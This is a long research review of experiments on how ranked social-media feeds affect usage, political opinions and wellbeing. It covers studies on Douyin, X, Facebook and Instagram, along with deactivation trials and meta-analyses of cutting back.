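Neither study followed people long enough to measure a habit. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that paid one group to go without personalisation and another to stop using the app. The first group went without it by logging out of their accounts, according to Gao's *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (2022). Afterwards that group used Douyin significantly less than the control group, thought worse of it and rated their own work or study as more efficient. The group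 that had stopped using the app went back to using it about as much as before and reported worse mental health.

This result is hard to explain by habit alone, since a month without the app should weaken a habit more than a month on a duller version of it. Both groups left their accounts idle, so an out-of-date profile doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Perhaps the people who used the plain version learned how much of the app's appeal came from the ranking and thought less of it. Logging out probably also cut them off from accounts they followed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues planned a second run for December 2024 to January 2025, with four weeks of monitoring afterwards and a question about whether the recommendations had got worse.

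### The reminder that kept people up

If people scroll for longer than they mean to, a reminder to stop seems a simple remedy. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, tested one on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip, so the campaign changed at most about one in 400 of the videos a user saw in a day.

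The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, against 2% of the control users. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Among people who saw a clip because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

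Luo and colleagues think the system learned from the reminders what some users would watch. Suppose it puts a viewer's chance of finishing a celebrity clip at 5% when the true figure is 30%. At 5%, celebrity clips never score highly enough to appear, so the system gets no evidence to correct its estimate. The bonus pushed such a clip into the feed. If the viewer watched it, the system got that evidence and could keep using it after the bonus ended. Because this platform also ranks by predicted engagement, it treats someone who watches an actor say goodnight and then keeps scrolling as someone who likes videos of that actor.

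Several findings fit this account. The mix of recommended videos shifted lastingly towards games, anime and sport and away from books, cars and farming. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most. People also became more likely to watch recommended videos of nearly every kind, and the increase did not depend on how closely a video was related to celebrity content. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that the clips had simply worked as adverts for celebrity videos. In that case, the increase should have been largest for celebrity-related videos.

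Other findings fit this account less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. The account also predicts the largest changes among people whose feeds had previously held a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Some of the change in mix could also reflect the time of day, if people who stay up later watch more games at 2 a.m. than at noon.

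Ordinary habit could also explain part of the persistence. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, about a third of the paid group's reduction remained in the three weeks after the payments ended, and about a fifth in the three weeks after that. After the sleep campaign, a little under half of the extra total use remained. Habit can't explain the initial rise in use, though, and Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing what the feed showed them.

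The study can't show whether anyone was worse off, because the researchers had usage logs but no surveys or sleep records. An extra half hour at 2 a.m. might have meant lost sleep for an office worker or better videos during a break for a night-shift worker. Luo and colleagues describe the change as better matching people with content, and note that this works against the campaign's aim.

The experiment shows that a reminder delivered through a feed can become training data for that feed. It doesn't show that reminders backfire in general, because it combined a message to stop with a video made by someone famous. No group saw the same celebrities saying something else, or the same message in plain text.

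### Limits, pauses and defaults

The limits in the "Digital Addiction" experiment cut use over 12 weeks, but they were stricter than the ones phones usually offer. Users can immediately override the limits in Android's Digital Wellbeing and Apple's Screen Time, whereas most participants in the experiment had to wait for more time or couldn't get it at all. The surveys also walked people through setting limits based on how much they said they wanted to use each app. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have reduced use less. Participants spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone.

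Before the experiment, only 5% of participants used any app to limit their phone use. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that people don't know about these apps or find them too easy to evade. The participants may also have wanted limits more than most people do. The 16% cut is therefore better read as what firm, carefully set limits can achieve than as a forecast for an optional menu setting.

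Interruptions may also help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, built an app that periodically interrupted short-video viewing with a live image of the viewer, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. In a laboratory test with 84 people, the interruptions helped viewers stop of their own accord. The black screen was meant as a control, but people most wanted to use that version, and some said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image. A laboratory session can't show whether people would still respond to the interruptions after a month or keep the app installed.

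In Bao's simulations, breaks, default limits and larger units of viewing all improve long-run welfare. A default limit reaches people who would never look for the setting, but a single limit suits some of them badly. The SMART Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, would have given every user a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. People in the "Digital Addiction" sample averaged five times that limit, and two-fifths of them thought they used their phones the right amount.

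European regulators are concentrating on the features that keep a session going. *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Breaks the Law* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding, which TikTok can contest, that the app's design breaks EU law. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines ask platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default for children, and to keep notifications off during sleeping hours. Unlike the celebrity clips, these changes add no new videos to the feed. The recommender would still retrain on what people did under the new settings, so a test of the changes would need to run for more than a week.

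## Do ranked feeds change political beliefs, and do the changes last?

Platform logs don't record political opinions, so researchers have to change some users' feeds at random and then survey everyone in the study. The surveys ask for opinions on policy and current events, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. They also measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Researchers usually measure this warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. People can change their opinions without liking their opponents any less, so a finding on one measure may not hold for the other.

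### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments that altered the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological feed. People whose feeds changed spent much less time on the platforms, and on both they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, however, the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

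Two related experiments showed people fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Neither change altered political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, who worked on the project.

Some researchers doubt the experiments show that ranking matters less to people's politics than critics assume, partly because of Meta's role. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the academics could test only changes that the company had approved. In a letter to *Science* about the Facebook experiment, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that a platform can also alter its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. If Facebook toned down its ranking for the election, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a milder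 algorithm than the usual one.

The chronological feed was also an odd comparison because it showed people more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. A null result for this feed doesn't show that every other way of ordering posts would have had the same effect.

Another objection is that the participants were already using ranked feeds when the experiment began. If ranking had affected their politics, it could have done so long before, and three months without it might not have undone the effect.

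### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this last possibility without X's cooperation. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The polling firm YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. About three-quarters of them were on the ranked feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off.

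The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who finished. Those who switched the algorithm on became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. On an index of these questions, they ended 0.12 SD to the right of people who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison included about three times as many people, so a lack of data doesn't explain why no effect was detected. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

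The table gives some of the answers at the end of the seven weeks.

| Starting feed | Assigned feed | Share of policy priorities that match Republican ones | Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Don't view Ukraine's president positively | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
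| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

People who had used the algorithm, whether before the experiment or only during it, gave similar answers, which differed from those of people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The experiment randomly assigned who switched feeds, so differences between people who started on the same feed are effects of the switch. But people had chosen their own starting feeds, so differences between people who started on different feeds may have other causes.

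Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some users follow the strangers whose posts the algorithm shows them. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow political activists, and the entire increase was in follows of conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed.

The researchers also used a browser extension, which a minority of participants agreed to run, to check what people would see in the chronological tab at the end of the experiment. For people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, that tab contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than for people who had stayed off it. No such difference existed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off at that point would have removed its recommendations, but people would still have seen posts from the accounts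 it had led them to follow.

### What a switch-off test can miss

Suppose a ranked feed affects a person's opinions in two ways. It has a current effect, *C*, which exists only while the person uses the feed. It also leaves a residue, *R*, made up of the accounts the person has followed and the opinions they have already formed. Let *f* be the share of the residue that fades during the experiment. Then:

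effect of switching on = *C* + *R*

effect of switching off = −(*C* + *f* × *R*)

On X, switching the ranked feed on had an effect of 0.12 SD, and switching it off had an effect of about zero. If *C* and *R* have the same sign, *C* and *f* must both be close to zero. In that case, nearly all of the effect was residue, and hardly any of it faded in seven weeks.

On Facebook, researchers measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which was about zero. They would get this result if the algorithm had never changed anyone's mind, so that *C* and *R* were both zero, or if it had changed many people's minds years earlier and they had stayed changed. Random assignment can't distinguish these cases because both groups start with the same residue, which cancels out in the comparison.

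A platform has the same problem when it tests its ranking by turning it off for a sample of long-standing users. The holdouts described in the first section avoid this problem only if they begin before the change they are meant to measure.

Deactivating an account removes both the ranked feed and the accounts a person follows, so deactivation experiments should capture some of the lasting effect that ranking has through those followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed the researchers' preset threshold. Both results are consistent with a lasting effect, but they don't show that ranking caused it, because leaving a platform also removes friends, groups and advertisements.

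Another possible explanation for the asymmetry on X is that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older than the other participants and more likely to have a college degree and to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that it could still come from traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

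The chronological users had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since they had to choose to avoid it. If its effects never faded, these users should already have shown them when the experiment began, unless the algorithm had changed since they last used it.

The evidence that the changes last is also indirect. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and the researchers surveyed people only at the end of the seven weeks. They inferred that the changes last from people who had used the algorithm beforehand and whose views didn't shift when they stopped. This is reasonable evidence that the effect can last seven weeks, but it doesn't show what happens after a year.

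### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between X's two tabs changes everything about the feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the feed's exposure to posts expressing hostility or contempt for democracy. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight signs of these attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

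The 1,256 people who completed the study used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts, because it was wary of censorship. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

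People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. If feelings responded in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The mismatch could be noise, or it could reflect the choice of posts, since the inserted ones agreed with the participant's own politics.

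In short surveys inside the feed, the changes in exposure moved participants' anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by about 4. By the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, the differences in emotion were no longer significant, but the difference in warmth towards the other party remained. The researchers didn't check whether it lasted longer.

These results help show that immediate reactions predict later attitudes poorly. In the Twitter audit, people felt worse about the other political side right after reading ranked tweets. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, run on the same platform later that year, people who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks showed no change in affective polarization. The reactions may have faded between visits, or the entertainment that the algorithm also promotes may have diluted them.

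The reranking experiment found a change in feelings, but the feed-switching experiments on Facebook and X did not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. He adds that an election campaign may have made people more sensitive. The reranking experiment's design may also help explain the difference, because it included only people whose feeds already contained at least 5% political or social content and measured their feelings within a day.

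The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's account of the version Science published in 2025, people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If so, a platform that ranks by engagement loses some engagement when it shows people less hostility.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a contest for feed algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own. Their browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking.

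| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant fall in polarization on its own |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | Polarization fell by 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | People reported worse experiences (0.064 SD) |
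| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | People spent less time on X |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | Polarization fell by 0.044 SD, and people reported worse experiences (0.068 SD) |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The algorithms had no significant effect on empathy towards the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed.

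The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the fall in polarization was significant at the 5% level. If the algorithms had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing that threshold. But the estimates for all five algorithms pointed towards less polarization, which makes a fluke less likely. The differences between the algorithms were too small to show which one works best.

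Averaged over the five algorithms, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, says the team doesn't know why X was different. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best for its business, so a change can reduce polarization without losing users' attention.

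People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD). The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and posts challenging people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. The algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes also replaced some political posts with ones from accounts the person didn't follow, and may have removed posts that people valued. Two algorithms designed to benefit society would therefore have scored worse in a survey asking users whether they liked the new feed.

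### How large are the effects, and how long did anyone watch?

The experiments measured different things over very different periods.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time under the change | Feelings about the parties | Policy opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological (Facebook, Instagram) | Up to three months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
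| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked (X) | Seven weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological (X) | Seven weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | Seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | Seven days | 2.5 degrees cooler to the other party | Not measured |
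| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Three to four months at the last survey | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Not measured |

Stray and colleagues treat their 1.5 degrees as similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 1.5 is a change in the gap between feelings about the two parties, while the 2.1 covers only feelings about the opposing party.

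Both teams express their results as years of change. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues describe their effect as reversing two and a half years of the trend. The conversion makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly rise is tiny on a 100-degree scale. It also compares a national change over decades with an effect measured while the treatment was still running.

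Stray and colleagues' experiment ran for several months but found an effect no larger than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment did. This suggests that a feed's effects on feelings don't build up steadily, though Piccardi and colleagues' treatment was also aimed much more directly at hostile posts. Stray and colleagues think that people finish adjusting to a new ranking within about three months, so the effect they measured would already have levelled off. They don't claim that it would last if people returned to the old feed. They argue that a platform could keep the new ranking indefinitely, whereas one-off exercises for reducing polarization move people by an average of 5.4 degrees and their effects then wear off.

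Both experiments reranked feeds only in desktop browsers. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only through its website. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so up to 70% of a participant's use could have been on a phone, where the feeds were unchanged. People willing to install software that alters their feed may also differ from other users. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension for the longer experiment, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the people who remained may not represent users in general.

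Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would cover phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test these predictions. Writers who adapt might write more constructively, or they might learn which phrases the classifier scores highly.

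### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

The best-known claim about recommenders and politics is that YouTube leads viewers step by step towards extreme videos. A recommender might do this without changing what viewers believe. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to estimate the recommender's effect on viewing. Gauthier and colleagues cite this study as one of several on YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already agree with. But automated accounts have no beliefs, so studies that use them can measure only what the system shows.

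Liu and colleagues (2025) found that short-term exposure to slanted YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues group this work with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. The rabbit-hole theory also holds that people are radicalised over months of viewing. A short experiment can weaken the claim that a few recommendations radicalise people, but it doesn't show what a year of them does.

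### Engagement ranking or X's ranking?

The X experiment moved opinions in one direction, and it took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company. The effect may have come from ranking by engagement, from the owner's preferences or from both.

Some features of the algorithmic feed are to be expected from engagement ranking. Its average post had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It contained more entertainment, more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Its political content was also more conservative, whatever the user's politics. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological feed. For Republicans and Independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%.

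Musk's ownership can't fully explain this tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. That evidence covers what people saw and doesn't show that their opinions changed.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied engagement ranking without a platform owner's involvement. They built a small news site where people clicked one article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, which stood in for a like or a share. Each click added one point to an article's ranking score, and in the engagement-driven version a highlight added 100 more. That version also ranked articles separately for readers on the left, centre and right.

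People with more extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they chose ranked higher, and more moderate readers on the same side saw and clicked them more often. Over time, what people read on the site became more extreme, and the gap between left and right widened. The experiment with people tested the highlight bonus and the separate rankings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers measured what people read but not whether their beliefs changed. The scoring rule treats left and right the same, so any tilt towards one side would have to come from the readers or the articles.

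Engagement ranking might not single out hostility in the same way. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A feed ranked by engagement would then contain more hostility mainly because it contained more political posts. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking did favour angrier political tweets, perhaps because its formula at the time weighted replies far more heavily than likes.

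An engagement formula could tilt a feed towards one party without anyone intending it, if that party's activists attracted the most reactions. An owner could produce the same tilt by changing a few weights. Comparing X's feed with a chronological one can't distinguish these causes, because switching tabs changes the whole system. The direction of the effect in 2023 is also weak evidence about other platforms, or about X now that it has rebuilt its ranking.

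On X, opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and Independents and barely among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure of this. A platform that amplified both sides might push conservatives to the right and liberals to the left, leaving the average opinion unchanged. Guess and colleagues looked for widening disagreement on issues as well as for shifts in attitudes, and didn't find it on Facebook or Instagram, but they tested for it by switching the ranking off.

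## Does time on ranked feeds harm wellbeing over months and years?

Researchers measure wellbeing by asking people how happy, anxious, depressed or satisfied with life they have felt lately, and usually combine the answers into one index. Some researchers pay people to leave a platform, and others study what happened when a platform first reached a community. Still others keep people on the platform and change what the feed shows. Quitting Facebook removes much more than the ranking, so a better mood afterward is evidence of harm from Facebook as a whole.

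### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with the rest. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2018 and published it as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month in exchange for $102. In a sample of about 1,600, people who left for the four weeks before the midterm elections had wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher than the comparison group.

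*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Meta drew the sample and deactivated the accounts, and some of its staff are co-authors, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

The experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. They paid everyone else $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, they asked people how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

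People who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result is not after adjustment for the 61 outcomes the researchers had registered. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD.

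The estimated benefit of leaving Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD. The estimates for men and older women were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, which Meta's own unpublished research helped to create. But the researchers had not preregistered this breakdown, and the differences between the groups fall just short of significance. On Facebook, by contrast, the effects were larger for people over 35.

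About a quarter of the participants also let the researchers track which phone apps they used. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which people spent on other apps. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day. People spent about nine of those minutes off the phone and the rest on TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, web browsers and other apps, several of which also rank by predicted engagement. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram mostly with other feeds. If ranked feeds in general make people unhappy, the experiment understates how much.

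Two features of the experiment could push the estimate up instead. Participants knew they had given something up and may have expected to feel better, and those who stayed away longer received $125 more. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, so the results may not hold for people who would never agree to leave.

### When Facebook reached the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges in stages, admitting only people with a verified college email address. By September 2005 it had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates at the first hundred colleges to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. They compared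 the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a starting level of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits made them most prone to mental illness. Those students also reported more depression diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use.

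The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have moved in parallel at colleges that got the site early and colleges that got it late. This is open to doubt because the early colleges were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also made a comparison that doesn't rely on the assumption, between students at the same college, in the same survey, who had lived with Facebook for different lengths of time. It gave them rare evidence on delayed effects, showing that the harm grew with the length of exposure over as much as two and a half years.

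"Social Media and Mental Health" suggests that Facebook harmed students' mental health by leading them to compare themselves unfavourably with other students. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students' beliefs about their classmates' drinking also shifted after Facebook arrived, while their beliefs about other drugs did not, which matches what people posted at the time.

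This is the best evidence that harm from a social platform can build up over years, but Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed during the rollout. Facebook added one in September 2006, so only the last few survey waves could reflect it. Students mostly looked at one another's profiles, so an engagement formula can't have chosen what upset them. A ranked feed might worsen such comparisons by showing people the most popular photos of the most popular parties, but the college data can't show whether it does.

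### Hiding the toxic posts

Piccardi and colleagues' participants reported less anger and sadness while using a feed with fewer hostile posts. But in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that several weeks of a politer feed left people feeling worse.

Researchers recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another in mid-2025. Participants installed a browser extension, described to them only as a way to improve their social media experience. The extension sent each post and comment to a classifier that estimates what share of readers would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. For a random 60% of participants, the extension hid anything with an estimated share above a third. Of the rest, half saw their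 normal feeds and half had a similar amount of randomly chosen content hidden. The filter cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%.

After six weeks, people with the filter scored 0.15 SD worse on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control groups. At the start, 31% of participants had such symptoms. At 12 weeks the gap was 0.13 SD, though fewer people answered that survey. Hiding posts at random did no detectable harm, so the disruption of losing posts doesn't explain the result. People with the filter were also no more likely than the others to say their experience had changed, so expectations are an unlikely cause.

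Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from one another. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD at six weeks, but only the second wave answered that question then, and including the first wave's later answers lowers the estimate to 0.21. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from pages and public figures. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organized more around topics than friends. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear side came from the participant's own side. People can still learn from a friend's rude post about an election what the friend cares about, and that someone else is angry about the same thing.

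The size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. Dropping out was unrelated to the treatment, but the plausible range runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Hiding roughly one item in thirteen also appears to have harmed wellbeing more than twice as much as quitting Facebook improved it in 2020. Both estimates could be right if a feed does people a lot of good and a lot of harm that nearly cancel out, but it is at least as likely that the smaller experiment overestimates its effect.

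If the direction of the effect is right, the experiment suggests that quick measures of mood can mislead. A platform that surveyed people inside the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did, might conclude that removing hostility helps, while a survey six weeks later showed the opposite. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because one removed political hostility and the other removed rudeness of any kind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, because toxic posts also harm the people they target. They suggest labelling such posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

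Experiments that changed the ranking itself have found no effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues moved X users between the ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks and detected no change. Stray and colleagues tested the five alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge over several months and also detected no change. Masciantonio and Gugushvili's TikTok trial, described earlier, found no measurable effect on mental health either.

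### Trials of cutting back

Most other experiments ask people, often students, to limit social media or give it up for a few weeks. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of these trials and concluded that they don't support a link between social media and mental health. He averaged every outcome together, from satisfaction to loneliness to depression, as *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* notes in After Babel, a newsletter founded by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Later reviews, including *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), separated the outcomes. The newest review is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026.

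| Review | Evidence pooled | Improvement from cutting back, in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, as After Babel gives his figures | 27 studies | All outcomes together: 0.088 (just includes zero) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | Wellbeing: 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| May and colleagues | 10 trials, 1,491 people | Depression: 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression: 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32); anxiety: 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34); wellbeing: 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |

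The reviewers report similar effects but interpret them differently. Burnell and colleagues describe their effect size of 0.17 as only weak support for restricting social media. The 2026 preprint presents effects of about the same size as a low-cost way to improve public health, and estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That projection assumes that a gain measured over one to three weeks, mostly in college-aged volunteers, would hold for everyone.

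The pooled estimate also conflicts with the largest experiment, in which people who left Facebook in 2020 reported an improvement in depression of only 0.039 SD. That is less than a fifth of the pooled estimate, and the experiment had more than four times as many participants as the preprint's 35 studies combined. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in effect, because many of the smaller trials restricted several platforms at once, leaving participants fewer alternatives, and the 2020 control group had also taken a week off. But volunteers in a small "digital detox" trial know what the researchers hope to see, and small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. May and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for this publication bias, but no statistical adjustment can correct for participants' expectations.

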